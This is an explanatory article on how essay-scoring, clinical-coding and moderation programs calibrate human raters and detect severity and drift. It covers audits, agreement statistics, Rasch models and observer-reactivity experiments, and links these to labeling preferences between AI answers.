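# Rater Calibration and Drift: What Essay Scoring, Clinical Coding and Content Moderation Show for AI Preference Labeling

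## How a scoring team is calibrated

Rater calibration means keeping many people to one standard as they judge items by a shared guideline. Raters include teachers who score essays, hospital coders who turn patient records into diagnosis codes, moderators who decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules, and workers who pick the better of two AI answers. Each rater sees only a small share of the items, but the result for any one item should not depend on who judged it or when.

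Essay scoring shows the whole procedure well because the states that buy it publish the rules and sometimes send in auditors. In *Constructed-Response Scoring*, McClellan (2010) set out the requirement for ETS, a large American testing organization, that which rater scores a response must matter no more than which version of the test the student took. Hiring people who know good writing does not achieve this, because two competent readers can interpret phrases in the scoring guideline, or rubric, such as "ample support" and "tight control", differently. More precise wording helps. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) cites a project in which changes such as replacing "a thorough and accurate explanation" with "the required concept" raised agreement between raters by up to 30 percent. But wording can only help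 so much because raters judge an essay as a whole, so scoring programs tie the words to examples.

### From sample essays to qualified raters

In the spring of 2012, fourth graders in Florida had to write a story that mentioned a camel ride for the state's writing test. Pearson, the company that scored the test, had a team of at most 156 raters score about 193,000 fourth-grade essays from 1 to 6. *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment* (Geisinger, Römhild and Chin, 2012) describes an audit of this work, which placed observers in the scoring rooms.

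Before raters begin scoring, a panel of experts reads a sample of student essays and sets a reference score for each. This step is called rangefinding or benchmarking. In Massachusetts, under the 2017 rules in Cognia's *MCAS Scoring Specifications*, staff prepared 75 to 100 responses for each question that asked students to write about a text, plus about a dozen candidates for anchor examples. The panel normally saw the responses without scores but in descending order, which must have hinted at the scores. State officials made the final scoring decisions in the meeting. In Texas, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), educators agree on a score for each anchor and discuss their reasons. The written notes that accompany the anchor come from that discussion.

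An anchor example is an item with an agreed score and a written reason for it. Florida's raters received a binder of 18 anchors, three for each score, such as a weak, a middling and a strong 4. The notes covered focus, organization, supporting detail and the conventions of written English. Trainers told raters to compare a new essay with the anchors more than with the rubric, so in practice the choice of anchors sets the standard.

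Training took three days. A scoring director went through the anchors and their notes, and the candidates then scored practice sets of low-scoring essays, then high-scoring ones, then essays from the crowded middle of the scale, and finally a mix of all three. Practice sets deliberately include atypical essays. The *2025 RICAS Technical Report* from Rhode Island's education department (RIDE) describes practice sets with very short responses, unusually creative ones and ones that mix traits of several scores, whereas anchors and qualifying essays are typical of their score.

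Candidates then scored two qualifying sets, 40 essays in all. To pass, they had to match the reference score exactly on at least 60 percent of each set and on 70 percent on average. Those who fell short could try a third set. At the Jacksonville center, which handled the fourth-grade essays, 142 of the first 224 trainees qualified. At the two centers for older grades, fewer than half of the first intake passed, and both centers invited back people who had narrowly failed. These candidates scored largely the same qualifying essays, some in a new order, and the auditors objected that a person might pass by remembering the scores. Everyone who qualified then spent at least two days on practice scoring, under the same checks as in live work, and Pearson dismissed those who did badly.

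### Live scoring

Two raters now read the camel story on their own screens, and neither knows the other's score. If the scores match or differ by one point, the child receives the average. If they differ by more, such as a 3 and a 5, the story goes to a supervisor or an especially accurate rater for a third reading. Trainers told raters to expect to score about 20 essays an hour.

The same queue also contains hidden seeded items, which are essays that already have a reference score. In Florida, roughly one essay in seven was seeded, and nothing on the screen distinguished it from the rest. McClellan explains that the aim is to observe how raters score when they don't know they are being tested. The rate of seeding varies with the team. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) gives two worked examples, with a seeded item at about every twentieth response for an experienced,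 stable group and at every tenth for people who score only occasionally.

A supervisor in Jacksonville sat with 10 to 12 raters and reread at least 5 percent of the team's essays, paying more attention to raters who were struggling. When a rater's accuracy on the seeded essays fell below 70 percent, the software warned the rater and alerted the supervisor, who might then score essays side by side with the rater. The software rechecked the rater's accuracy after ten more essays. If it was now below 60 percent, the rater received a special set of ten essays and had to score seven correctly. The software locked out raters who failed and returned every essay they had scored to the queue for a new reader. Over three days in April, an observer counted four raters who were removed for poor accuracy and six who quit, some out of frustration with the task.

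Teams also recalibrate raters when there is no sign of trouble. Twice a day, the Jacksonville raters scored one to three essays labeled on screen as calibration essays, then saw the correct score with an explanation. Massachusetts was stricter where it relied on this method. From the second day on a question, raters began each morning with five pre-scored responses and could start work only after matching the existing scores on four. Those who fell short had to review the five responses with a leader, who decided when they could begin. Raters who fell below the daily standard a third time could no longer score that question.

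These procedures did not always keep raters in agreement. At the center scoring eighth-grade essays, the rate at which two raters gave the same score stayed below the 60 percent target for much of the project, despite extra calibration sessions. The final figure reached 60 percent only after the state and Pearson rescored essays while Geisinger and colleagues watched, so it reflects the corrected scores more than the raters' consistency.

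Software now does part of the scoring. In Rhode Island's 2025 writing test, it supplied the final score for the 90 percent of responses on which its confidence was highest, and expert raters scored the other 10 percent. In Texas, people rescore at least a quarter of the English-language responses to check the software. People therefore score fewer responses than before, but these include more of the difficult ones, and errors in the human standard can spread to software that learns from it.

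### The basic terms

The camel story can illustrate the vocabulary. Suppose that its reference score is 4.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often raters match each other | Two raters both give the story a 3 |
| Accuracy | How closely a rater matches the reference scores | Both of those raters are one point off |
| Severity | A rater's tendency to score lower than others on items of equal quality; the opposite is leniency | One rater averages half a point below colleagues on the same pile of essays |
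| Drift | A change over time in how a rater applies an unchanged guideline | A rater gives the story a 4 in week one and would give it a 3 in week four |
| Shared drift | Drift in which raters move together | The whole team moves from 4 to 3, and its members still agree |
| Divergence | Drift in which raters move apart | Half the team moves to 3 and half to 5 |

Agreement is the easiest of these to collect, since it needs only two readings of the same essay, and the easiest to misread. McClellan writes, "Raters can agree and both be wrong in the same way." In the extreme case Geisinger and colleagues give, a team that scores every essay a 3 has perfect agreement, but its scores carry no information about the essays.

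The two measures can differ widely even when a team does well. Florida's fourth-grade raters matched the reference score on 79 percent of seeded essays but matched each other on only 60 percent of ordinary ones. Part of the gap arises because two raters who are each right 79 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will both be right on only about 62 percent of essays. Seeded essays are also easier, because experts choose them as clear examples of a score, while ordinary work includes borderline cases. High accuracy on seeded essays is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on borderline ones, so programs need second readings as well. When raters have scored different essays, estimating their severity takes a statistical model.

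Second readings cannot reveal shared drift. Seeded items can, provided that the reference scores set by experts do not change. Massachusetts, however, allowed leaders to build the morning sets from recently scored responses on which two people had agreed, one of whom could be an ordinary rater. If the leaders and the team had both become stricter, the new reference scores could have become stricter too.

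### Changes in scores that are not drift

Average scores can fall without any rater drifting. In 2012 Florida deliberately raised its expectations for correct English and supporting detail. The panel chose anchors with the stricter criteria in mind, and raters trained on them. Only 27 percent of fourth graders reached a 4, the score the state had been using to judge its schools. The state would have had to lower that mark to 3, which 81 percent reached, to keep the result close to earlier years.

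Geisinger and colleagues considered two other explanations and largely discounted both. The writing prompts had produced ordinary scores in pretests, and it was hardly credible that writing across a whole state had collapsed within one year. The raters were matching the new reference scores, so their scoring had changed because the standard had changed. The auditors call this explanation an educated guess, and a second rule change complicates it, because every essay now had two readers, whose average could be 3.5, just short of the mark.

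The items can change too. Early in the scoring of Florida's tenth-grade test, which asked for persuasive writing, raters encountered a run of essays that mostly told stories, and the directors had to teach the whole group how to apply the rubric to them. ETS warns that over longer periods, students' answers change until some anchors no longer resemble what raters see. Sometimes the right answer changes, as it did for questions about whether Pluto is a planet.

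A program can tell these cases apart by mixing old essays into the current queue and comparing the new scores with the original ones. Massachusetts did this with 200 earlier responses for questions that linked one year's test to the next. If the guideline is the same and the old essays now score lower, the raters have changed. If the old essays keep their scores while the average for new ones falls, the new essays are probably the cause. A guideline change between the two scorings invalidates the comparison, so programs have good reason to record the date of every change.

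### Inside a calibration meeting

In a calibration meeting, raters score the same items, compare their scores with each other's or with reference scores, and discuss the differences. The Florida centers held one every morning for all raters, with a scoring director in charge. It opened with announcements and a review of anchors, often those on either side of a troublesome boundary, such as the one between scores 3 and 4. One morning at the tenth-grade center, the raters then received an essay from the low end of score 3. Each rater read and scored it alone, and then an associate director went through it with the group and took questions.

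Afternoon meetings were smaller and only for raters whose figures were poor. An observer in Jacksonville saw groups of 17, 19 and 22 on successive days. The first meeting lasted half an hour and covered three essays that had received both 3s and 5s. The next day's group compared a strong 3 with a weak 4, and the director pointed to the better essay's more precise language and complete story line. Raters asked how to handle terrible handwriting (ignore it), how long a good essay should be (no set length), and how to treat a child who had evidently run out of time.

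Trainers announce the reference score for an anchor essay at once, because the raters are there to learn what a 4 looks like. Raters score practice and calibration essays before seeing the reference score, since a score given afterward would not show their own judgment. In Florida's training sessions, supervisors collected the score sheets and returned them with the correct scores and each candidate's percentage. The group then discussed mainly the essays on which the candidates had disagreed.

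Trainees cannot change a reference score by disputing it. A state official told the Jacksonville trainees, "The score will not change no matter what you say." They could ask why an essay had received its score, but not why it had not received another, and trainers at the tenth-grade center also ruled out arguments based on imaginary essays. In the benchmarking meeting, by contrast, experts argue because the score has not yet been set. A reference score can still be wrong, and a well-run program has a way to correct it outside training. In one of ETS's worked cases, staff flag any seeded or calibration item on which fewer than 60 percent of ratings match the reference score. An expert rereads the item, and the program replaces it if the score proves mistaken.

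Scoring teams keep records of calibration. Rhode Island's staff record every benchmarking decision, which becomes final when state officials sign off. Florida's supervisors logged each rater's problems and the help the rater had received. The online calibration essays stayed on file with their notes, and at the tenth-grade center, raters who joined late had to work through all the earlier ones. Teams may now meet online. Rhode Island's raters work from home on a common schedule, with cameras on, and directors call them back into video meetings for coaching. The Florida auditors thought daily review probably kept the rubric in raters' minds, but that is an observer's impression, and only trials can show whether meetings improve scoring.

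### The counterpart in preference labeling

A preference label records which of two AI answers a rater judged better. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) reanalyzed data from an OpenAI project in which people compared pairs of machine-written summaries. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions then guided the training of the summarizer. Most of the essay cycle can be applied to this work: a guideline, anchor pairs with an agreed winner and a reason, a qualifying test, seeded pairs, second labels on the same pair, and meetings about the pairs that divide the team. Severity largely stops mattering, because a harsh rater who marks both answers down equally still picks the same winner. Drift is still a problem, because a team may slowly come to value a confident tone over a correct detail, which changes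 its labels even though the guideline is the same. A plain choice between two answers also can't show that a rater was nearly right, as a score of 3 instead of 4 does, and experts may not agree on a winner to use as the reference. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that testing companies keep large pools of trained raters, many of them in the work for years, while AI developers often hire through crowdsourcing sites or for temporary projects, where a few unusual raters can affect the labels much more.

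## How rater severity and drift are measured

Suppose five raters score the same 20 anchor examples in week 0 and again in week 8, on a scale from 1 to 6. In week 0, each rater matches the reference score on 18 examples, scores one a point too high and another a point too low. No two raters miss the same example. Each rater is therefore 90 percent accurate. Any two raters disagree on four examples, so their agreement is 80 percent.

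By week 8, all five raters have become stricter and score the same eight examples one point too low, though they had all scored them correctly before. This lowers each rater's average by 0.4 points. Accuracy falls to 50 percent, but agreement stays at 80 percent because the raters' scores all changed in the same way.

Suppose instead that two raters score those eight examples a point too high, two score them a point too low, and the fifth scores them as before. Accuracy falls to 58 percent on average and agreement to 48 percent, but the team's average score doesn't change.

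| | Average error | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 0 | 90% | 80% |
| Week 8, all five drop | −0.4 points | 50% | 80% |
| Week 8, two rise and two drop | 0 | 58% | 48% |

A team that tracked only agreement would miss the shared drift, and a team that tracked only its average score would miss the divergence.

Real drift is less uniform. If each rater had lowered the ratings of eight examples picked separately at random, two raters who otherwise always matched would agree on only about 52 percent of examples. Agreement can therefore fall even as both raters become more severe.

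### Kappa and the choice of yardstick

Percent agreement also depends on how common each score is. If two raters each pass 80 percent of essays at random, they will both pass 64 percent and both fail 4 percent, so they will agree on 68 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing the result by the largest possible value of that difference. With 84 percent observed agreement, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.50.

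Weighted kappa also accounts for the size of each disagreement. In the usual version, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) notes that programs use it much more often than the plain version, because a 3 against a 4 is a smaller problem than a 1 against a 6. But weighted kappa responds weakly to small, steady shifts. If the 20 anchors cover the scale fairly evenly, the shared drop lowers each rater's weighted kappa with the reference scores only from about 0.98 to about 0.9, although exact accuracy falls from 90 to 50 percent. Weighted kappa between two raters stays at around 0.95.

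Whether a team compares its raters with each other or with reference scores matters more than which formula it uses. Eckes (2017) warns in *Rater effects* that different agreement coefficients can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same data, and that they describe the group without showing which rater is causing the problem.

Reference scores also contain errors. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, studied almost 80,000 scores from Slovenia's school-leaving examination. They object to treating senior raters' scores as the truth, because nothing shows that senior raters are unbiased or much more consistent than others. Unless the expert panel is large, its random errors make ordinary raters look less reliable than they are.

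Comparing raters with their colleagues does not solve the problem, because the rater who differs most from the others may be the best one. Wu (2017) makes this point in *Some IRT-based analyses for interpreting rater effects*, which itself uses such comparisons. For example, if most of a team gives middling scores to be safe, a rater who clearly separates weak essays from strong ones will look like an outlier.

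### Separating severity from quality

In live scoring, raters read different essays, so a low average may come from a severe rater or from a weak pile. The standard tool for separating the two is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, describes it among several models for scoring essays. It predicts how likely a rater is to give one score rather than the score just below it:

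log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

- Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower score.
- θ is the quality of the student's work.
- δ is item difficulty, where "item" means the question or writing task that the student was set.
- ρ is the rater's severity.
- τₖ is the threshold for score k, which is higher when raters in general are reluctant to go from k−1 to k.

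All four terms on the right are in logits, the unit of the natural logarithm of odds. Raising severity by one logit has the same effect on a score as lowering quality by one logit.

As an example, an essay with a quality of 0.5 is scored from 1 to 3 on a task with a difficulty of 0. The threshold is −1 for reaching a 2 and 1 for reaching a 3. For a rater of average severity (0), the log odds are 1.5 for a 2 over a 1 and −0.5 for a 3 over a 2. The probabilities of the three scores are therefore about 12, 55 and 33 percent, and the expected score is 2.21. For a stricter rater, with a severity of 0.5, the probabilities are about 21, 58 and 21 percent, and the expected score is 2.00, about a fifth of a point lower.

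Differences between real raters can be larger. Wu analyzed a university entrance examination in which 20 raters scored 886 students' essays on a scale of 0 to 8, with two raters per essay. Severity ranged from −0.47 logits for the most lenient rater to 0.88 for the most severe. The gap was worth more than one score point, which Wu considers large for such a high-stakes examination. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a model of this family to reanalyze AI summary ratings.

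### Why raters must overlap

The model can separate severity from quality only if some essays have more than one rater. Suppose one rater's essays average 3.2 and a colleague's average 3.7. If they have no essays in common, the half-point gap could come entirely from the raters or entirely from the essays. Now suppose both also score the same 30 essays, and the first rater's scores average 3.4 while the colleague's average 3.6. The first rater is then about 0.2 points stricter, and the remaining 0.3 points come from differences in quality between the essays they scored separately.

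Analysts can also compare two raters through a third. If Ana and Ben score some of the same essays, and Ben and Carla score other essays in common, an analyst can compare Ana with Carla. But if two scoring centers share no essays, the analyst can't tell whether one center is stricter or received weaker essays. Assigning essays at random helps because each center then gets essays of about the same average quality, though it doesn't show how much two raters would differ on the same essay.

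The amount of overlap between raters also matters. Park simulated ten raters who scored 1,080 essays between them, with two raters per essay. In a balanced plan, each rater read 216 essays and shared some with every colleague. In an unbalanced plan, two of the raters read only 50 and 60 essays. For these two, the bias in most of the estimates was less than 2.5 percent under the balanced plan. Under the unbalanced plan, it was more than 6 percent for one and more than 10 percent for the other. Severity estimates are therefore least reliable for part-time raters and late recruits.

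Even with perfect overlap, the model cannot distinguish a change in severity shared by all raters from a change in the quality of all essays. Its predictions depend only on the difference between quality and severity, so adding half a logit to every essay's quality and every rater's severity leaves them unchanged. Analysts usually resolve this by setting the average severity to zero, as Zupanc and Štrumbelj did in their own model. If the whole team then becomes half a logit stricter, the results will show worse essays and no change in average severity. To detect shared drift, the analyst has to include seeded items and hold their quality at previously established values.

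### Following severity over time

The basic model gives each rater one severity for the whole project. The simplest way to model change over time is to add one term per week, shared by the whole team. This term detects a general shift toward strictness if seeded items link the weeks. It can't detect divergence between raters, because two raters who become stricter and two who become more lenient cancel each other out.

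A fuller model estimates a separate severity, ρᵣₜ, for each rater r in each period t. An analyst can then see that one rater became stricter in week 3 while another did not. But if a rater scores 200 essays over eight weeks, each weekly estimate uses only 25 of them. Its margin of error is almost three times as wide as that of a single estimate from all 200, so some of the apparent change from week to week will be noise.

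This model also ignores something that supervisors know, which is that a rater who was strict last week will probably be strict this week. A Bayesian version builds that in. Bayesian methods combine new data with a prior expectation, and here the expectation for each period is the rater's severity in the period before:

ρᵣₜ ~ Normal(ρᵣ,ₜ₋₁, σᵣ)

In this formula, a rater's severity this period is around last period's, with a typical change of σᵣ. The analyst estimates σᵣ separately for each rater. It is near zero for a steady rater and large for a changeable one.

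Suppose that a rater's severity was 0.2 logits in week 5, and that the scores from week 6, taken alone, suggest 0.9 with a standard error of 0.4. A model with independent weeks would report a jump to about 0.9. If this rater usually changes by only about 0.2 logits a week, the linked model gives the new data a weight of 20 percent and estimates 0.34. If the rater usually changes by a full logit, the data get a weight of 86 percent and the estimate is 0.80. (The calculation treats the week 5 figure as exactly known, which a real analysis would not do.)

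The gain is greatest when raters share few essays in each period, because neighboring weeks supply data that a single week lacks. The analyst also gets a figure for how much each rater changes over time, which helps in long projects such as a two-year study of classroom observation. However, the estimates respond slowly to sudden changes. If the steady rater's scores suggest 0.9 again in week 7, the estimate rises only to about 0.5. With little data, the results also depend heavily on how much drift the analyst expected at the start, so an analyst who assumes that raters hardly ever change will find little change.

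### A control chart for seeded items

Most supervisors need a quicker check than a statistical model. One option is a control chart, a tool from factory quality control. It plots a rater's weekly accuracy on seeded items and marks a lower limit. Accuracy below that limit is unlikely to be due to chance.

If a rater normally matches the reference score on 80 percent of seeded items and receives 40 of them a week, the weekly match rate will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or about 6.3 percentage points. A common rule flags a rater whose rate falls more than three standard errors below the baseline. Here that limit is about 61 percent, so the rule flags the rater for matching 24 or fewer of the 40 items.

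Such a limit produces few false alarms, since a rater whose accuracy is still 80 percent will fall below it in about 0.3 percent of weeks. But if the rater's true accuracy drops to 70 percent, errors rise by half and the expected result is 28 correct out of 40, which is still above the limit. The chance of an alarm in any given week is then only about 11 or 12 percent. The average wait for an alarm is almost nine weeks, and the chance of no alarm in the first four weeks is about 60 percent.

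A supervisor could set the limit at two standard errors, or about 67 percent. This cuts the average time to detection to between three and four weeks, but a team of 150 steady raters would then produce about three false alarms a week instead of about one every two weeks. Using more seeded items would speed up detection without adding false alarms. With 160 a week, the three-sigma limit gives a slightly better than even chance of catching the fall to 70 percent in the first week, but the rater spends more time on essays that already have a score.

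Pooling results across raters reduces the number of seeded items each rater needs to score to detect shared drift. Twelve raters scoring 40 seeded items each produce 480 results a week, which puts the team's lower limit at about 74.5 percent. If everyone's accuracy falls to 70 percent, the team's chart has about a 98 percent chance of showing the drop in the first week, while most of the individual charts still look normal.

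Florida's struggling raters took a ten-essay test and needed seven correct scores to stay. By the same arithmetic, ten essays are too few to reliably distinguish a rater whose true accuracy is 80 percent from one whose true accuracy is 60 percent. The first would fail about 12 percent of the time, and the second would pass about 38 percent of the time.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show the direction of the errors. A rater who misses 12 of 40 items has become severe if all 12 scores are too low, but inconsistent if half are too high and half too low. A second chart, showing the average signed error, separates the two cases. A supervisor would handle them differently because the severe rater needs to review the boundary between two scores, while the inconsistent one may be tired or may not understand the rubric.

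### The trap in rescoring old papers

Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) found, in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, that old papers can receive lower scores from this year's raters than from last year's even when the raters have not become stricter. The usual statistics, exact agreement and a t-test on the average scores, can both be misleading, depending on which old papers the program selects.

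McClellan and colleagues work through a case with only two scores, pass and fail. Last year, 80 percent of papers passed. A second rater that year passed 90 percent of the papers that had first passed and failed 60 percent of those that had first failed. The table shows what the program should expect from different selections of old papers if this year's raters behave in exactly the same way. Its last row extends the arithmetic to a sample with equal numbers of passes and fails.

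| Passes among the selected papers | Agreement with old scores | Change in pass rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in last year's test | 84% | none | 0.50 |
| 90% | 87% | −5 points | 0.41 |
| 70% | 81% | +5 points | 0.525 |
| 50% | 75% | +15 points | 0.50 |

The raters are identical in every row, but with equal numbers of passes and fails, they seem to have become much more lenient and less consistent. With 90 percent passes, they seem stricter, and their consistency rises when measured by agreement but falls when measured by kappa.

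The cause is error in the original scores. Some papers failed last year only because of a chance harsh reading, and most of these will pass on a second reading. Some weak papers passed by luck and will now fail. In a sample that mirrors last year's results, these changes cancel out. If the program adds extra failed papers, the sample includes more that failed because of a harsh reading, and the average goes up.

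Programs have good reason to select papers unevenly. If few papers received the top score last year, a proportional sample will contain hardly any of them, and the program can't check whether raters still recognize top work. One way to correct for the uneven selection is to reweight the table of old and new scores so that each original score counts as much as it did in last year's test. In the equal sample, counting the passes as 80 percent and the fails as 20 percent brings agreement back to 84 percent and the change in pass rate back to zero. Donoghue and colleagues caution that reweighting corrects the expected values but does not guarantee that the usual significance tests work.

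*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) tests a different remedy. The method groups papers by original score, compares last year's second readings with this year's new readings within each group, and then combines the results. This keeps the mix of papers from distorting the comparison. In a large simulation, the ordinary paired tests raised far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of each score. The combined tests raised false alarms in only about 1 to 2 percent of cases without drift, whatever the mix, and still detected most real shifts. The method requires a set of second readings from last year.

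The same problem arises outside comparisons between years. Donoghue and colleagues point out that it applies whenever one group of raters, or a piece of software, scores a set of papers and another group rescores a selection of them. A team that checks an automated scorer by rescoring equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring papers can therefore find a bias that comes entirely from its choice of papers.

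### Severity and discrimination

Research on drift mostly examines severity, but raters' ability to tell good work from bad, called discrimination, can also change. The usual many-facet Rasch model can't show this change because, as Park explains, it assumes that all raters discriminate equally well.

Park compared the two kinds of change in a simulation with a six-point scale. Each simulated essay had one true score. A rater formed a noisy impression of the essay's quality and compared it with cut points to assign a score. Severity depended on where the cut points lay. Discrimination depended on how far apart neighboring scores seemed to the rater, relative to the noise. A statistical model then estimated each essay's true score from the ratings.

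When Park made six of the ten raters stricter, the share of essays that the model classified correctly fell only from 84 to about 82 percent. The result was almost the same when the six became more lenient, and when some raters became stricter and others more lenient. Discrimination had a much larger effect. When Park doubled the raters' average discrimination from 2 to 4, correct classification rose from 62 to 84 percent. Although Park simulated an increase in discrimination, the result suggests that a loss would do far more damage than a change in severity.

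Severity matters more than the 2-point fall suggests, for two reasons. First, the classification came from a model that estimated each rater's cut points anew on each occasion and so could allow for the change. A program that averages raw scores does not. Second, a typical rater's cut points moved by only a quarter of the distance between neighboring scores, while average discrimination doubled. Under the simulation's formulas, a rater with a discrimination of 4 gives the right raw score to 76 percent of essays in the middle of the scale. Shifting the cut points reduces this to 68 percent, while halving discrimination, which still matters more, reduces it to 46 percent.

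Discrimination is also harder to measure. Park analyzed 12 months of scores from a national high school writing test with two kinds of model. In the model based on cut points, average discrimination rose from 5.8 to 8.9 over the year, which would mean that the raters had become much better at telling stronger essays from weaker ones. The graded response model, a standard alternative, showed no upward trend. This may be because most essays on the test fell in the middle categories, a condition under which the graded response model underestimated discrimination in simulations. The simulations don't prove that the raters improved, but using only one of the models would have hidden the disagreement.

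Using real scores, Zupanc and Štrumbelj estimated that differences between raters typically changed a Slovenian essay's final grade by 2 points out of 50, and by at least 5 points for one essay in ten. Most of this came from random variation in raters' scoring rather than steady severity or leniency.

Shared drift can matter less than random error for individual scores but more for averages, because random errors largely cancel out in an average and shared drift does not. Independent random errors of about half a point on each of 10,000 essays will typically move the average score by 0.005 points. If the whole team becomes 0.1 points stricter, the average falls by 0.1 points.

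## Experiments on what happens after training ends

In a scoring program, the essays, raters and supervision often change at the same time, so the records can show that raters drifted but not why. Psychologists in the 1970s studied the same problem under tighter control. To test ways of changing children's behavior, they hired students to watch children, in person or on videotape, and record each hug, shout or complaint with a symbol from a fixed code. They typically trained the students until the students' records matched each other or a reference coding, then let them work alone. Some projects also occasionally sent a second observer, in plain view, to code the same child.

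Both practices assume that observers work equally well when nobody is checking. *Reliability Assessment of Observation Data* (Reid, 1970) tested this with a code of 33 categories, 21 for what a person did and 12 for how others reacted. The observers had trained for a median of six hours and believed that nobody could check their work after training. Reid secretly compared their work with reference codings and found that accuracy fell for every observer. *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability* (Taplin and Reid, 1973) reports that the average drop was 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day of hidden checks.

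### No checks, random checks and announced checks

Taplin and Reid tested whether expecting a check would prevent the drop. They hired 18 women students at the University of Wisconsin for $1.50 an hour and used a slightly simpler code, with 26 categories. The students coded a film of three mothers and their four children in a living room. Each student coded a new five-minute segment once a day for twelve days, going through it once for each of five people on the screen. Accuracy was the percentage of entries that matched the reference coding, measured on the last three people.

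Training ended when an observer averaged at least 70 percent on two consecutive days, which took four or five sessions. Six other students never mastered the code and left. Taplin and Reid then told the observers that they would code new film that nobody else would code. Six expected no further checks. Another six expected the researchers to check a random 20 percent of their sheets after the work was finished. The last six expected checks only in announced sessions. These came on the third and sixth days, when the observers wrote "to be checked" on every sheet. In fact, the researchers had reference codings for every segment.

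| Session | Average accuracy, all 18 observers |
|---|---|
| Last two days of training | 78%, 81% |
| Days 1 and 2 after training | 65%, 67% |
| Day 3 (announced check for one group) | 71% |
| Days 4 and 5 | 68%, 57% |
| Day 6 (announced check for one group) | 65% |
| Day 7 | 61% |

Accuracy dropped by 16 points overnight. It fell in all three groups, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Each group had only six people, so only a large difference would have been significant.

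The observers who expected announced checks were significantly more accurate on the two check days than on the days just before and after. The other two groups showed no such rise. The averages in the table, which combine all three groups, were about 3.5 points higher on the first check day than on the days around it, and 6 points higher on the second. If the other groups' accuracy had stayed level, the six checked observers would have gained roughly 10 points the first time and 18 the second.

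Reid and DeMaster's *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data* describes two small pilot studies from 1972 in which the same thing happened with live children. These studies measured agreement between two observers, not accuracy. The first pair trained for three weeks in a preschool playroom and had to reach 80 percent agreement on three consecutive days. The researchers then told them that each would now watch a different child, but secretly assigned them the same child for the last 15 minutes of each day's observation. Agreement fell from 82 percent on the last day of training to 27 percent the next day, and never rose above 42 percent in the following nine days.

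Two other pairs expected occasional announced checks. Their agreement averaged between 57 and 66 percent on unchecked days, but 76 and 72 percent on the two check days. By chance, all four observers were taking a psychology course in which one lecture covered Reid's earlier experiment on secretly monitored observers. The teaching assistant, who was also one of the researchers, noticed that they looked surprised. Agreement on the day of the lecture was close to the training standard but fell again the next day.

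### Who is checking

Psychologists call this effect reactivity: people change their behavior because someone is measuring it. Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues (1973), in *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, found that it depends on who does the measuring. Two assessors checked the observers at the same time, each using a different version of the same code. When the observers knew which assessor would check them, their records consistently matched that assessor's more closely than the other's. When they didn't know they were being checked, their records matched both assessors' much less closely, and they recorded fewer disruptive behaviors than either assessor did.

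Kent, Kanowitz and colleagues (1977) had three groups of four observers use a nine-category code over 22 days. Measured agreement was higher when observers knew their agreement was being checked, when no monitor was present, and when the researchers compared observers only with members of their own group. Removing the monitor is unlikely to improve anyone's coding, so the higher agreement without one suggests that some observers compared notes or counted matches generously.

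These experiments support using hidden seeded items in essay scoring. The morning sets in Massachusetts and the labeled calibration essays in Florida were announced checks, so they showed only how well raters could score when they were trying to pass. A program that uses both hidden and announced checks could estimate how much its raters relax between announced checks by comparing the results on items of equal difficulty. Romanczyk and colleagues' result also suggests that having one supervisor reread a team's work is risky, because raters may learn to match that supervisor's personal standard.

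### Why accuracy falls on the first day

The first-day fall has at least three possible explanations: the observers forgot part of the code, they made less effort when they thought nobody was checking, or their training scores had overstated their ability.

Forgetting explains little of the initial drop in accuracy. Taplin and Reid's observers came on consecutive days, so they had only one night to forget, and most forgetting would produce a gradual decline. Telling observers that the day's work will be checked also wouldn't restore a rule they had forgotten. Accuracy averaged 68 percent over the first four days after training and 61 percent over the last three, so a slower decline may have followed the initial drop, but harder film could have had the same effect.

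Reduced effort fits the evidence better. Accuracy rose when the researchers announced a check, and agreement rose when four students suspected one. The low counts that Romanczyk and colleagues found during hidden checks also suggest that people were missing things. The group that expected random checks is harder to explain, because its members had a reason to be careful every day and still became less accurate. Perhaps the check was too far off to keep them careful, since it would come only after they had finished.

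The training scores were probably inflated as well. In each training session, the trainer first helped the observer code two of the people on the screen, stopping the tape at difficult moments and replaying them. The observer then worked alone to code the other three people in the same five minutes of film, and the day's score was based on those three. After training, both the help and the checks stopped.

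The passing rule also inflated the final training scores. Suppose an observer's true accuracy is 70 percent and her daily scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 6 points. Training ends only after two days at or above 70 percent, so her last two training days will average about 75 percent. Her expected score the next day is still 70 percent. On these assumptions, luck would account for about 5 of the 16 points.

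Some parts of the film may also have been harder to code than others. Taplin and Reid found that accuracy tended to be lower on segments that required a greater variety of codes (a correlation of −0.52). All the observers saw the film in the same order, so a difficult stretch just after training would have lowered the scores of all three groups.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by varying both the warning and the delay. The researchers would train raters until their scores stopped rising, then assign them at random to an announced or a hidden check, either the next day or after four weeks without any scoring. All the raters would score new items without help, and the researchers would rotate the items so that each appeared equally often in every condition. Suppose that the average score at the end of training was 81 percent and that the checks gave these results:

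| | Announced check | Hidden check |
|---|---|---|
| Next day | 76% | 68% |
| Four weeks later | 72% | 64% |

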